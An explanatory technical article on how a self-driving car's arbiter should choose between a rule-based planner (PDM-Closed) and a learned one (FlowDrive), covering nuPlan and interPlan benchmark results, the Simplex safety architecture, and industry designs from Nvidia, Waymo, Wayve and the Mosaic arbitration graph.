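# When a self-driving car should let a learned plan override a rule-based one

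## The two planners and the rule for choosing between them

A motion planner is the part of an automated vehicle's software that computes where the car will go over the next few seconds. Its output, called a plan or trajectory, is a list of future positions and speeds. A rule-based planner computes the plan from hand-written rules and formulas, while a learned planner uses a model trained on recorded driving or in simulation. Some systems run both at once and use an arbiter to choose which plan the car follows. One policy is to prefer the rule-based plan, because people can read the reasons behind it, and override it only when the learned plan is clearly safer and more human-like.

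### From perception to steering

A self-driving car's perception software turns camera and laser-scanner data into a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, and its prediction software estimates where those objects will move. The planner combines this information with a map and a route to produce a plan, which a controller converts into steering and acceleration. In nuPlan, the simulator used in most research comparisons of planners, a planner may return any sequence of positions and headings, even one that no car could drive. The controller and a simple model of the vehicle then turn that sequence into motion a car can perform (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*).

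Each plan covers much more time than the car spends following it. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) tests a planner that runs ten times a second, so each plan steers the car for a tenth of a second before the next one replaces it. According to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of an eight-second plan. Two plans that are identical for the first five seconds therefore produce the same steering now. At ten plans a second, an arbiter chooses between planners 600 times a minute.

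### PDM-Closed, step by step

Much of this research uses PDM-Closed (PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model) as its rule-based planner. Dauner and colleagues built it at the University of Tübingen and Bosch, and a hybrid version came first among 25 teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge.

PDM-Closed starts with a map that stores lanes as a network of connected segments. It searches this network for a chain of segments along the route and uses the midline of those lanes, called the centreline, as the path to follow. It then forecasts the movement of other road users by assuming that each one keeps its present speed and direction for the next eight seconds.

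How fast to drive along the centreline comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets the car's acceleration as

$$a \times \bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^{*}/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle in front and *s*\* the safety margin. The constant *a* caps the acceleration, and the exponent *δ* controls how sharply acceleration fades as the car nears its target speed. Engineers pick these constants by hand. Suppose *a* is 1 metre per second squared and the gap is twice the safety margin, so that the last term equals a quarter. A stationary car then accelerates at 0.75. A car already at its target speed brakes at 0.25. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car simply speeds up until it reaches *v*₀.

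Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed suited every scene, because one value made the car aggressive and another made it progress too little. PDM-Closed therefore runs the formula at five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) along each of three parallel paths, one on the centreline and one a metre to each side. This gives 15 candidate plans, called proposals, each four seconds long.

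A car does not track its intended path perfectly, so the planner next simulates each proposal with the same kind of controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses. It scores the simulated motion for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, using a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's own. The planner then selects the highest-scoring proposal and extends it to eight seconds. If that proposal would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner replaces it with an emergency brake. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) adds that this brake applies only when the car is travelling below 5 metres per second, and that it slows the car at 4.05 metres per second squared.

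The cycle takes 91 milliseconds, just under the 100 milliseconds between plans, compared with 27 for plain IDM. Dauner and colleagues also measured what each stage contributes. The full planner gets 92 out of 100 on nuPlan's reactive score. It gets 89 without the sideways offsets, 88 without the range of target speeds, and 86 without the forecast.

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. Every proposal stays within a metre of the centreline of the car's current lane, so if that lane is blocked, the car must wait unless moving over by up to a metre gives it enough room to pass. Dauner and colleagues report that attempts at lane changes often ended in collisions while the car was between two lanes. This limit is specific to PDM-Closed's design, not to rule-based planning in general. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, extended PDM-Closed with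 hand-written formulas that generate smooth candidate plans for every lane along the route. The resulting planner proposes lane changes.

### How learned planners produce a plan

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did. Engineers show it a recorded scene, compare its plan with the path the human then took, and adjust the model to shrink the difference. After enough examples, the model can map a new scene directly to a plan. But when the model's own plans move the car, small errors can compound. An error puts the car in a slightly unusual position, and the next plan is a little worse because the training data held few such positions. Dauner and colleagues show a learned planner that drifts off the road this way. They also tried adding a learned correction to PDM-Closed's plans. The reactive score stayed at 92 when the correction changed only the part of the plan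 beyond two seconds, but fell to 58 when it changed the whole plan.

A model trained this way also copies drivers' bad habits. *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025) needed an extra step to enforce the speed limit, because the human drivers in the data often broke it and the model learned to do the same.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without human examples to copy. The model drives in simulation and receives a numerical reward for each outcome, and training software adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Distelzweig and colleagues list three drawbacks: training takes a lot of simulated driving, trial and error is dangerous on a real road, and a good reward function is hard to write. The method can still produce strong results. GIGAFLOW, a closed-source planner that learned entirely by driving among copies of itself, scores 93.8 on nuPlan's reactive test,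 above PDM-Closed, though its training used none of nuPlan's recordings.

Generative planners differ in how they produce the plan rather than in where the training signal comes from, and most of them learn by imitation. They start from random numbers and turn them into a trajectory in several steps, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. A diffusion planner removes noise from the trajectory step by step. A flow planner such as FlowDrive learns a direction of travel from noise to plan. In training, the software draws a random vector *z*, takes a human trajectory *x*, and forms a mixture of the two,

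$$x_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,x$$

with *t* somewhere between 0 and 1. The model sees the mixture and the scene and must predict the difference *x* − *z*, which is the straight line from noise to trajectory. To plan, FlowDrive starts at pure noise, asks the model for the direction, moves an eighth of the way, and repeats until it has taken eight steps. Wang and colleagues timed this at about 40 milliseconds, against 73 for a diffusion planner with the same number of steps.

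A generative planner can produce different plans from different starting noise, so in principle it can either stay behind a slow vehicle or pass it, as human drivers do. But Wang and colleagues found too little sideways variety in FlowDrive's plans. Some manoeuvres are scarce in the training data, where a million nuPlan scenes may include about 350,000 of a stationary car and only one labelled as a lane change with a vehicle ahead. The team rebalanced the data, then built a second version, FlowDrive\*, which pushes the partly formed trajectory sideways midway through the eight steps. The remaining steps can bring it back into agreement with the road. FlowDrive\* generates 30 candidates this way and chooses among them with PDM-Closed's hand-written scorer. Le Large and colleagues pair this version with PDM-Closed as the "learned" planner, so a hand-written formula has already helped select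 its plan before the plan reaches any arbiter.

### nuPlan and interPlan

In *NuPlan* (2021), Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues proposed a common test for planners that learn from data. The nuPlan recordings cover 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Each test scenario starts from a recorded moment and runs for 15 seconds. Closed-loop tests matter most here. In these tests, the planner's output moves the simulated car and changes what happens next, whereas an open-loop test only compares a plan with what the human driver did.

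The two closed-loop scores differ in how other vehicles move. For the non-reactive score, they repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car does. For the reactive score, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they respond to the car ahead of them. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model.

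Each scenario's score is a weighted average multiplied by a set of penalties. The average combines four measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Time to collision stays above a threshold | 5 |
| Progress, relative to the human driver's | 5 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 4 |
| Comfort | 2 |

Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. Suppose a car keeps its distance from other road users (5 points), obeys the speed limit (4), covers 80 per cent of the distance the human drove (4) and brakes too hard for comfort (0). It scores 13 out of 16, or 81 on the scale of 0 to 100.

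Penalties reduce the scenario's score to zero if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, leaves the drivable area, or makes almost no progress. The car is at fault if it runs into something ahead, hits a stopped vehicle, or hits a neighbour during a lane change, but not if it is struck from behind. Driving more than 6 metres against traffic also reduces the score to zero, and driving between 2 and 6 metres against traffic halves it. The car with 81 would drop to 41 after three metres in the oncoming lane. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics favour conservative driving, and that a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that drives more like a person.

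Researchers usually report a planner's average score over Val14, a set of 1,118 ordinary scenarios of 14 types that Dauner and colleagues assembled. Most of the scenarios require little more than following a lane. Hallgarten and colleagues searched Val14 for hard cases and found 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of these low scores came from simulation failures, such as a car that was off the road at the start, and eight more came from simulated traffic behaving unrealistically. They found no lane change that required interacting with other drivers.

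interPlan is a set of 80 unusual scenarios made by adding obstacles, vehicles or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. It has ten each of construction zones, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians, parked vehicles to edge around, parked vehicles to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, in medium and in heavy traffic. It also changes nuPlan's scoring so that a car that stays stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, and it removes the penalty for driving against traffic at accident sites and for overtakes.

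Wang and colleagues give these closed-loop scores:

| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule-based | 75.60 | 77.33 | 31.20 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.87 | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive\* | Learned, with rule-based selection | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
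| Replay of the human recording | – | 93.53 | 80.32 | 14.76 |

On ordinary roads, PDM-Closed leads FlowDrive by less than two points in the non-reactive test and by nearly seven in the reactive one. Karnchanachari and colleagues caution that reactive traffic runs on the same formula as the IDM planner, which could give that planner an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed also builds its proposals from that formula, so part of its wider lead may come from the test itself. The replayed human in the bottom row scores badly on interPlan because the original driver never met the obstacles that the researchers added later, so the low score does not show how well humans drive.

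PDM-Closed's interPlan average combines very uneven scores. In the original tests by Hallgarten and colleagues, it scored 74 for edging around parked vehicles, where a metre of sideways room is often enough, and zero at accident sites. It scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios, although it never reached the target lane, mostly because it caused no collisions. It scored 9 for overtaking through the oncoming lane and passed the parked car only in the easiest of the ten cases, the one with no oncoming traffic.

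### The policy

Write *R* for the current rule-based plan and *L* for the current learned plan. Let *S* be a safety score and *H* a stated measure of human-likeness, with higher values better on both. The arbiter follows *L* only if

$$S(L) - S(R) \ge m_S \quad\text{and}\quad H(L) - H(R) \ge m_H$$

and otherwise follows *R*. The rule-based plan is thus the baseline, the plan that drives when nothing else has been shown. A decision to follow *L* instead is an override, and the quantities *m*<sub>S</sub> and *m*<sub>H</sub> are the margins that give "clearly" a meaning. The wording of the policy fixes neither of them. It could also be read as demanding a clear lead in safety and any lead at all in human-likeness, in which case *m*<sub>H</sub> only has to be above zero.

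The car uses the learned plan only when both conditions hold. It keeps the rule-based plan if the learned one is much safer but less human-like, or more human-like but only equally safe. Ties go to the rule-based plan. In Mosaic, Le Large and colleagues instead use an arbiter that picks the plan with the higher score and gives ties to the learned planner. The two-condition rule only compares the plans, so it does not cover the case in which both are dangerous. A working system also needs a separate safety check and a fallback such as an emergency stop.

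PDM-Closed is the default because its decisions are interpretable. An engineer who asks why it slowed down can look up the centreline it followed, the 15 proposals it compared, its forecast for each road user and the terms of the score that separated the winner from the rest. FlowDrive offers no comparable record because it produces its plan through eight passes of a neural network whose internal numbers have no assigned meaning. Le Large and colleagues describe the decision-making of learned planners as not directly accessible, which makes the output hard to interpret or verify. An interpretable plan is not necessarily safe, however, since a rule-based planner can still hit a pedestrian whose movement it forecast badly.

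### A slow cyclist ahead

For example, a cyclist might be riding at 15 km/h in the middle of the lane on a road with one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 50 km/h.

PDM-Closed's target speeds on this road are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 kilometres per hour. At 10 the car falls behind the cyclist. At any of the other speeds it catches up and then follows, because the IDM treats the cyclist as the vehicle in front. The rule-based plan is therefore to follow, and the sideways offsets cannot change this, because a car two metres wide that shifts one metre to the left still has its right-hand edge on the centreline, where the cyclist is.

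The learned plan moves out, overtakes with part of the car in the oncoming lane, and returns. Wang and colleagues show FlowDrive\* producing a similar manoeuvre around a slow vehicle when the neighbouring lane is free. But in tests by Le Large and colleagues, FlowDrive\* scored about 27 on interPlan's overtakes, which is poor, though better than PDM-Closed's 9.

If the car passes at 40 kilometres per hour, it gains about 7 metres on the cyclist every second, so moving from ten metres behind the rider to ten metres ahead takes just under three seconds and 32 metres of road. An oncoming car at the speed limit covers another 40 metres in that time. For the pass to be safe, that whole stretch must be empty and the cyclist must hold a steady line, which a constant-velocity forecast assumes. During the pass, the arbiter compares the two planners' latest plans nearly thirty times.

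nuPlan is an awkward judge of this scene. Its simulated cyclist repeats a recording and cannot flinch or swerve when the car comes alongside, and in the reactive test an approaching vehicle would tend to brake as soon as the car entered its lane, as few drivers can be relied on to do. The overtake could also lose half or all of its score under nuPlan's wrong-way rule and nothing under interPlan's. Under the policy, the car stays behind the cyclist unless the overtake comes out as clearly safer than following, as well as closer to what a human driver would do.

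## Choosing which planner drives by default

An arbiter that decides ten times a second will often lack clear evidence for either plan. A cyclist's next move may be hard to predict, or the two plans may score almost the same. The controller still needs a plan each time, so designers must choose in advance which planner drives when the comparison is inconclusive. That planner is the default, and the other drives only when the evidence clearly favors its plan.

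### Three arrangements

With a rule-based default, the car follows the rule-based plan until the arbiter has evidence that the learned plan is clearly better. The policy studied here works this way, and so does confidence-aware reinforcement learning, in which the learned planner takes over only where the data give strong enough evidence that it is better. With a learned default, the car follows the learned plan until a check finds it dangerous or doubtful, then falls back on the rule-based plan. With no default, the arbiter scores both plans and the car follows the one with the higher score, as in Mosaic except when the scores tie.

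A learned default can work with a single judgement, namely whether the learned plan is acceptable. The other two arrangements compare the plans. Suppose that safety scores run from 0 to 100, that the policy's margin is 5 points, and that a learned default accepts any learned plan scoring at least 70. Suppose too that the learned plan is always human-like enough to meet the policy's other condition. The arbiters then choose as follows:

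| Rule-based plan scores | Learned plan scores | Rule-based default | Learned default | No default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 83 | Rule-based | Learned | Learned |
| 80 | 72 | Rule-based | Learned | Rule-based |
| 40 | 60 | Learned | Rule-based | Learned |

When the rule-based plan scores 80 for safety and the learned plan scores 72, the learned default accepts the learned plan because it passes the check, even though the rule-based plan is eight points safer. When the scores are 40 and 60, it rejects the learned plan and falls back on the worse rule-based plan. A designer can prevent this second mistake by checking the fallback as well. When the scores are 80 and 83, the rule-based default uses the plan that scores three points lower, which is a real loss of safety only if the scores are accurate to within three points. If they are less accurate than that, an arbiter with no default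 will often choose between the plans based on measurement error.

### The Simplex architecture

The learned default has the same basic structure as Simplex, an older architecture that engineers first developed for upgrading feedback control and radar systems safely. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described a plant that never adopted a process improvement its own researchers had demonstrated. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped production. The three developed Simplex so that operators could install new control software in a running system even if the new software contained errors.

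The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this makes upgrades either useless or dangerous. With three computers, a new version on one of them always loses the vote, however good it is. A new version on two of them always wins, and if it has a bug, the system fails. Simplex drops the vote and gives the programs unequal roles. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies Simplex to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

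Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It can be complex, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The high-assurance controller is there to keep the system stable and safe, even if it performs less well.
- The decision module watches the system and switches to the high-assurance controller when the other one's next action might be unsafe.

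In a car with two planners, the learned planner would be the high-performance controller, the rule-based planner would be the high-assurance controller, and the arbiter would be the decision module. Papers on Simplex often call the high-assurance controller the "baseline", but it does not drive by default, so it is called the backup here.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program, prevent it from adding or deleting items, and check that its output is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

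A driving plan is harder to check than a sorted list because no quick test can show that a plan is right. For control systems, Sha proposes checking only whether the system would still be recoverable after carrying out a command. The decision module always rejects a command that might lead to instability. Otherwise, Sha writes, "we give it the benefit of doubt". The policy studied here gives that benefit to the rule-based plan instead.

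How much the check contributes is clear from a small model in Sha's 2001 article on the subject, which Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises in a set of slides. The model makes reliability depend on a program's complexity *C*, the effort *E* spent developing it, the running time *t* and a constant *k*:

$$R = e^{-kCt/E}$$

With *kCt* = 1 and *E* = 10, one program that receives all the effort has a reliability of 0.905. If three teams split the effort, each program's reliability falls to 0.741. A majority vote succeeds if at least two programs are right, which has a probability of 0.833, lower than the single program's reliability. But if a perfect check can pick out any correct result, one correct program is enough, and reliability rises to 0.983. Sha acknowledged that a perfect check is hard to achieve, and the vote calculation also assumes that the three programs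 fail independently. For a car, the model suggests that a second planner may not justify the effort spent on it unless the arbiter can tell good plans from bad.

In a Simplex architecture, the controller that does most of the driving can be one that its designers trust very little. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition, yet make the neural controller the default. They run it on a separate part of the computer from the safety monitor and the backup, so that a crash, delay or cyberattack on the neural side should not disable either of them. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and report that switching to the backup prevented faults caused by the neural controller.

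### What the Simplex guarantee requires

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car meets the requirement of not touching the wall, but it can no longer brake in time. The safe states are those from which the car can still stop before the wall. Engineers therefore have to work out the boundary of this smaller set, called the recovery region, so that the module can switch before the system crosses it.

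Jäger and colleagues write the decision as a formula. Let *x* be the present state, *x*′ the state predicted one step later if the high-performance controller acts, and *X*<sub>S</sub> the set of states that are safe under the backup. Then the controller in charge is

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} C_p(x) & \text{if } x' \in X_S \\ C_a(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *C*<sub>p</sub> is the high-performance controller and *C*<sub>a</sub> the backup. (Their full version also imposes a waiting time before control returns.) They applied it to a delivery robot that travels at up to one metre per second on a pavement two metres wide and must stay within a metre of its path. For a machine this simple, they could analyse which starting positions and headings the backup can recover from.

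The guarantee also depends on the computer and on the model of the world. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have planned for. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guarantee derived from a mathematical model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

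The Boeing 777 comes close to the ideal case. Sha describes its normal flight controller as sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. Those laws had been used for more than 25 years, and the 777 should stay within the range of flight they can handle.

PDM-Closed was tested in simulation but not proven to recover from a defined set of traffic situations, and its constant-velocity forecast can be wrong. In the overtake from the previous section, the car is partly in the oncoming lane when it is halfway past the cyclist. If PDM-Closed had to take over there, it would be in the position where its designers found that lane changes often ended in collisions. A strict Simplex arbiter would have to block the overtake before it began, because the backup might not be able to finish or abandon it safely. If the backup is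 weak enough, using the learned planner by default under such an arbiter makes the car as cautious as using a rule-based one.

Some applications do allow a late switch. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up. The pilot was the default controller, and the backup had one well-defined job, which was to avoid the ground. A car's backup has to avoid people, who can change direction.

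### Replacing the proof with checks while driving

*Black-Box Simplex* is a version of the architecture that does without an advance proof of the backup. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) introduces it for cyber-physical systems (CPS), meaning machines that software controls. Instead of proving beforehand that the backup always works, the decision module checks the particular way out that the backup offers at each step:

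1. The high-performance controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that would bring the system to safety after that command.
3. The decision module simulates the command followed by the sequence.
4. If the whole simulation is safe, the system carries out the command and stores the sequence. If not, it follows the sequence it stored earlier.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stopped lorry 30 metres ahead and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs about 24.1 metres to stop. The learned planner keeps proposing to hold the car's speed, which covers 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. The decision module accepts the first four of these steps because they leave 24.4 metres, enough for the car to stop. A fifth would leave only 23.1 metres, so the module rejects it. The car then follows the braking plan it stored at the fourth step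 and stops about 30 centimetres short of the lorry. A real design would leave a larger gap, but the order of events would be the same.

Under this scheme, a bad suggestion from the backup cannot by itself cause a crash, because the decision module will reject it. The suggestion can only make the car give up a good learned plan unnecessarily. PDM-Closed could therefore serve as the backup without anyone first proving it safe, provided that the car starts with a safe stored plan and each stored plan ends in a state that stays safe.

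Some proof is still needed, because the check itself must be correct. In traffic, the check relies on a forecast of what other people will do. If the forecast assumes that a cyclist will keep a straight line, the check can approve an overtake that ends in a collision when the cyclist swerves. Stopping is not always a safe way to end a plan either, for example in a fast lane with traffic behind. An arbiter that uses the rule-based planner by default could likewise allow an override only while it has a checked plan for returning to a safe state.

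### Nvidia's two stacks

NVIDIA states that its DRIVE AV software, which drives the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end stack for "core driving" alongside a classical safety stack. A stack is the whole chain of software from the sensors to the driving commands. In an end-to-end stack, one trained system turns sensor data into a driving plan, without separate hand-designed stages for perception, prediction and planning. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes the two stacks as a source of redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

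Nvidia's system uses a learned planner by default and a rule-based one as a fallback. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES technology show in January 2026 that when the system is not very confident, a "policy and safety evaluator" decides to "go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system", as TechInformed reported.

Other accounts of the same software seem to describe a system with no default. According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Nvidia's Sarah Tariq said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned one. *Navigating San Francisco*, a written summary of an Nvidia video, likewise describes both stacks proposing plans and a final module choosing the one that best meets safety and comfort constraints. These accounts are second-hand, and they may describe the same evaluator as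 Huang did, since low confidence in the learned plan could lower its score. Neither specifies what happens when the two plans are equally good, which is when a default matters most.

DRIVE AV differs from the policy studied here in both Huang's and Tariq's accounts. In Huang's, the learned stack drives by default and doesn't have to be better than the classical stack, which takes over only when doubt arises. In Tariq's, the learned plan has to compare well, but no one mentions a margin, so a slight lead would be enough. Neither account makes human-likeness a separate condition. The learned model acquires human habits from its training data, and the evaluation covers safety, confidence or comfort.

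The system has reached customers more slowly than Huang expected. In January he forecast a US launch in the first quarter of 2026 and a European one in the second. *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S.* (Rivers, 2026) reported in mid-November that customers in California would get MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, Mercedes's name for the product, late in the year, with some city streets added in early 2027. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco) reported in October that Mercedes plans to give selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich early access at the end of 2026 and to open orders in Germany in the first half of 2027. Mercedes already sells a similar system in China, but it built that one with the Chinese company Momenta, according to *Mercedes bringt neuen Fahrassistenten in die USA* (2026), so the Chinese system is not evidence about Nvidia's evaluator.

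MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Mercedes and Nvidia also want to build Level 4 cars, which need no driver within their operating area. TradingPedia's *Mercedes Deepens NVIDIA Alliance for Auto-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that the design the two companies announced in October still included a parallel safety stack, but that they gave no launch date. Potter found in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of Nvidia's European driverless projects was yet running as a full commercial service.

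La Rocco's test rides show how hard it is to infer from a car's behaviour which planner drives by default. In San Jose the car waited longer than necessary, left gaps unused and kept strictly to the speed limit. In Berlin it handled manoeuvring lorries and cargo bikes without help, but once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. Either planner might be tuned to drive cautiously, and a passenger cannot tell which one planned the turn.

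### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs driverless cars, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that a pure end-to-end system can fail in ways that are hard to understand. Its remedy is an independent onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory from the main driving system against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

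This is a verifier, a pass-or-fail safety check that leaves the main system in control whenever its plan passes. As Waymo describes it, the check compares a plan with limits, whereas the policy compares it with a rival plan from a rule-based planner. A trajectory that is safe enough goes ahead even if a simpler one would be safer, and the main system does not have to drive more like a human than an alternative to keep control.

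Waymo's checker is also AI-based. The company says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The limits may be explicit, but engineers cannot necessarily trace how the checker determined that a plan would break one, whereas they can with PDM-Closed's 15 proposals. Nesti and colleagues allow for neural networks that estimate where a backup can recover, but advise certifying a network's behaviour before putting it in a safety monitor.

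A separate checker helps most when it detects what the driving system missed. Waymo calls its layer independent, but that doesn't establish whether the layer and the driving system make independent mistakes. Two systems can run separately and still miss the same hazard, for instance if engineers trained both on data with few examples of it. According to Foo's summary of Sha's article, no method ensures that programs written by separate teams have independent faults. A hand-written checker would probably fail in different situations from a learned planner, which is one reason to keep some rules in the system even if they produce poor driving on their own.

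### Wayve's objection

Reuters reported in July 2026 that Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software, objects to programmed safety logic because it becomes brittle in unusual cases. A rule may block the only sensible move in a situation its author didn't anticipate.

Results from interPlan give this objection some support. PDM-Closed scored zero at accident sites, where interPlan had to waive the wrong-way penalty because it would have penalised the correct manoeuvre, though the rule makes sense on an ordinary road. Waymo partly agrees with the objection. It prefers to let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant, and it replaced many specialised modules with a few large models.

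But the learned planners did not solve these cases either. FlowDrive and Diffusion Planner both had lower average scores than PDM-Closed on interPlan. Wayve's software may do much better than these research planners, but the fact that rules fail in a situation does not by itself show that a learned plan will be good there. Huang argues that Nvidia's model can break a rare situation down into ordinary ones it can handle, but Nvidia still keeps the classical stack for cases where confidence is low.

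The reply also depends on whether the rules plan a path or only check one. Planning a way through the accident site takes judgement about an unfamiliar scene, but a check only has to detect that a proposed path would hit someone, and the physics of a collision are the same there as anywhere else. Traffic laws are a weaker basis for a check, since drivers sometimes have good reason to cross a solid line. A designer who accepts Wayve's point about planning could still keep hard limits on collisions and treat most traffic laws as preferences.

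A rule-based default with an override answers only part of the objection. The car can abandon a poor rule-based plan when the learned one is clearly better, but someone has to write the score used to compare them. If that score heavily penalises entering the oncoming lane, the arbiter will keep the car behind the obstacle no matter how good the learned plan is.

### When each default makes sense

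The choice of default can be written as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the arbiter knows, that the learned plan is really the better one. Let *c*<sub>L</sub> be the cost of following the learned plan when the rule-based one was better, and *c*<sub>R</sub> the cost of following the rule-based plan when the learned one was better. Following the learned plan has the lower expected cost when

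$$p > \frac{c_L}{c_L + c_R}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the arbiter should follow the plan that is more likely to be better. If wrongly following the learned plan is nine times as bad as wrongly following the rule-based one, *p* must exceed 0.9, so the rule-based planner should drive by default. If wrongly following the rule-based plan is nine times as bad, *p* need only exceed 0.1, and the learned planner should drive unless there is strong evidence against it.

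The quality of the baseline affects *p* before the arbiter examines either plan. On nuPlan's ordinary roads with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed clearly outscores FlowDrive, so there is some reason to doubt a learned plan that departs from PDM-Closed's. That reason no longer holds at an accident site, and it would disappear on ordinary roads too if the learned planner were GIGAFLOW, which outscored PDM-Closed on the same reactive test. A default chosen for one pair of planners may therefore be wrong for another pair, or for the same pair on a different kind of road.

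Validation determines how far the arbiter's estimate of *p* can be trusted. A learned planner may score well on average but have been tested little in the scene at hand, such as overtaking a cyclist with a car approaching. Until it has been tested there, a high score is weak evidence, which favours the rule-based default. Simplex requires less evidence about the learned planner, because its guarantee depends on the backup and the check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can then change the main controller without repeating the safety verification, a considerable advantage for a company that retrains its model often. Under the policy studied here, each new version of the learned planner has to be validated again before it can override the rule-based one. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a backup.

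The harm from choosing the wrong plan depends on the situation and on whether a driver is watching. Behind the cyclist, wrongly keeping the rule-based plan causes a short delay, while wrongly overtaking could cause a head-on crash, so the threshold for overriding the rule-based plan should be high. On a motorway, a rule-based planner that brakes hard for a harmless plastic bag could cause a rear-end collision, so the case for keeping its plan is much weaker. An attentive driver can catch either mistake, which makes a learned default easier to defend in a Level 2 car than in a driverless one. However, the driver has to stay attentive, and Rivers warns that systems which work very well can lull drivers into a false sense of security.

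## Scoring the two plans for safety

An arbiter needs a safety score for each plan before it can determine that the learned one is clearly safer. It has to calculate both scores within a tenth of a second, before the car carries out either plan, with only a forecast of what other people will do. Mosaic, published in April 2026 by researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, does this for plans from PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*. It first discards any plan that it predicts will soon cause a crash, then gives each remaining plan a score that combines safety, progress and comfort.

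### Arbitration graphs

Mosaic arranges its decision as an arbitration graph, a structure that researchers first developed for robot soccer. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes its parts. Each behaviour component does one job, such as following a lane or changing to the left one. It has a condition that determines whether the job makes sense in the current situation, and it returns a command, which for a car is a trajectory. An arbitrator chooses among the components by a fixed method, such as taking the first applicable one on a priority list or the one with the lowest cost. An arbitrator can also be one of the options another arbitrator chooses from, so engineers can build a large decision out of small ones.

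In the original design, a component's own condition was the main protection against a bad manoeuvre. Spieker and colleagues added a verifier that checks each command before an arbitrator may select it. If the best option fails the check, the arbitrator tries the next best. The last option is an emergency behaviour so simple that it needs no check.

The researchers tested this in a driving simulator, on a lane change with a fast vehicle approaching in the target lane. They deliberately made the condition for changing lanes too lenient. Without the verifier, the car chose to change lanes at 1.9 seconds and crashed at 5.3 seconds. With the verifier, the arbitrator rejected the lane change, and the car stayed in its lane until the other vehicle had passed. Because the researchers designed the scenario to provoke a crash, it shows how the verifier works but not how often it would help in ordinary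 traffic.

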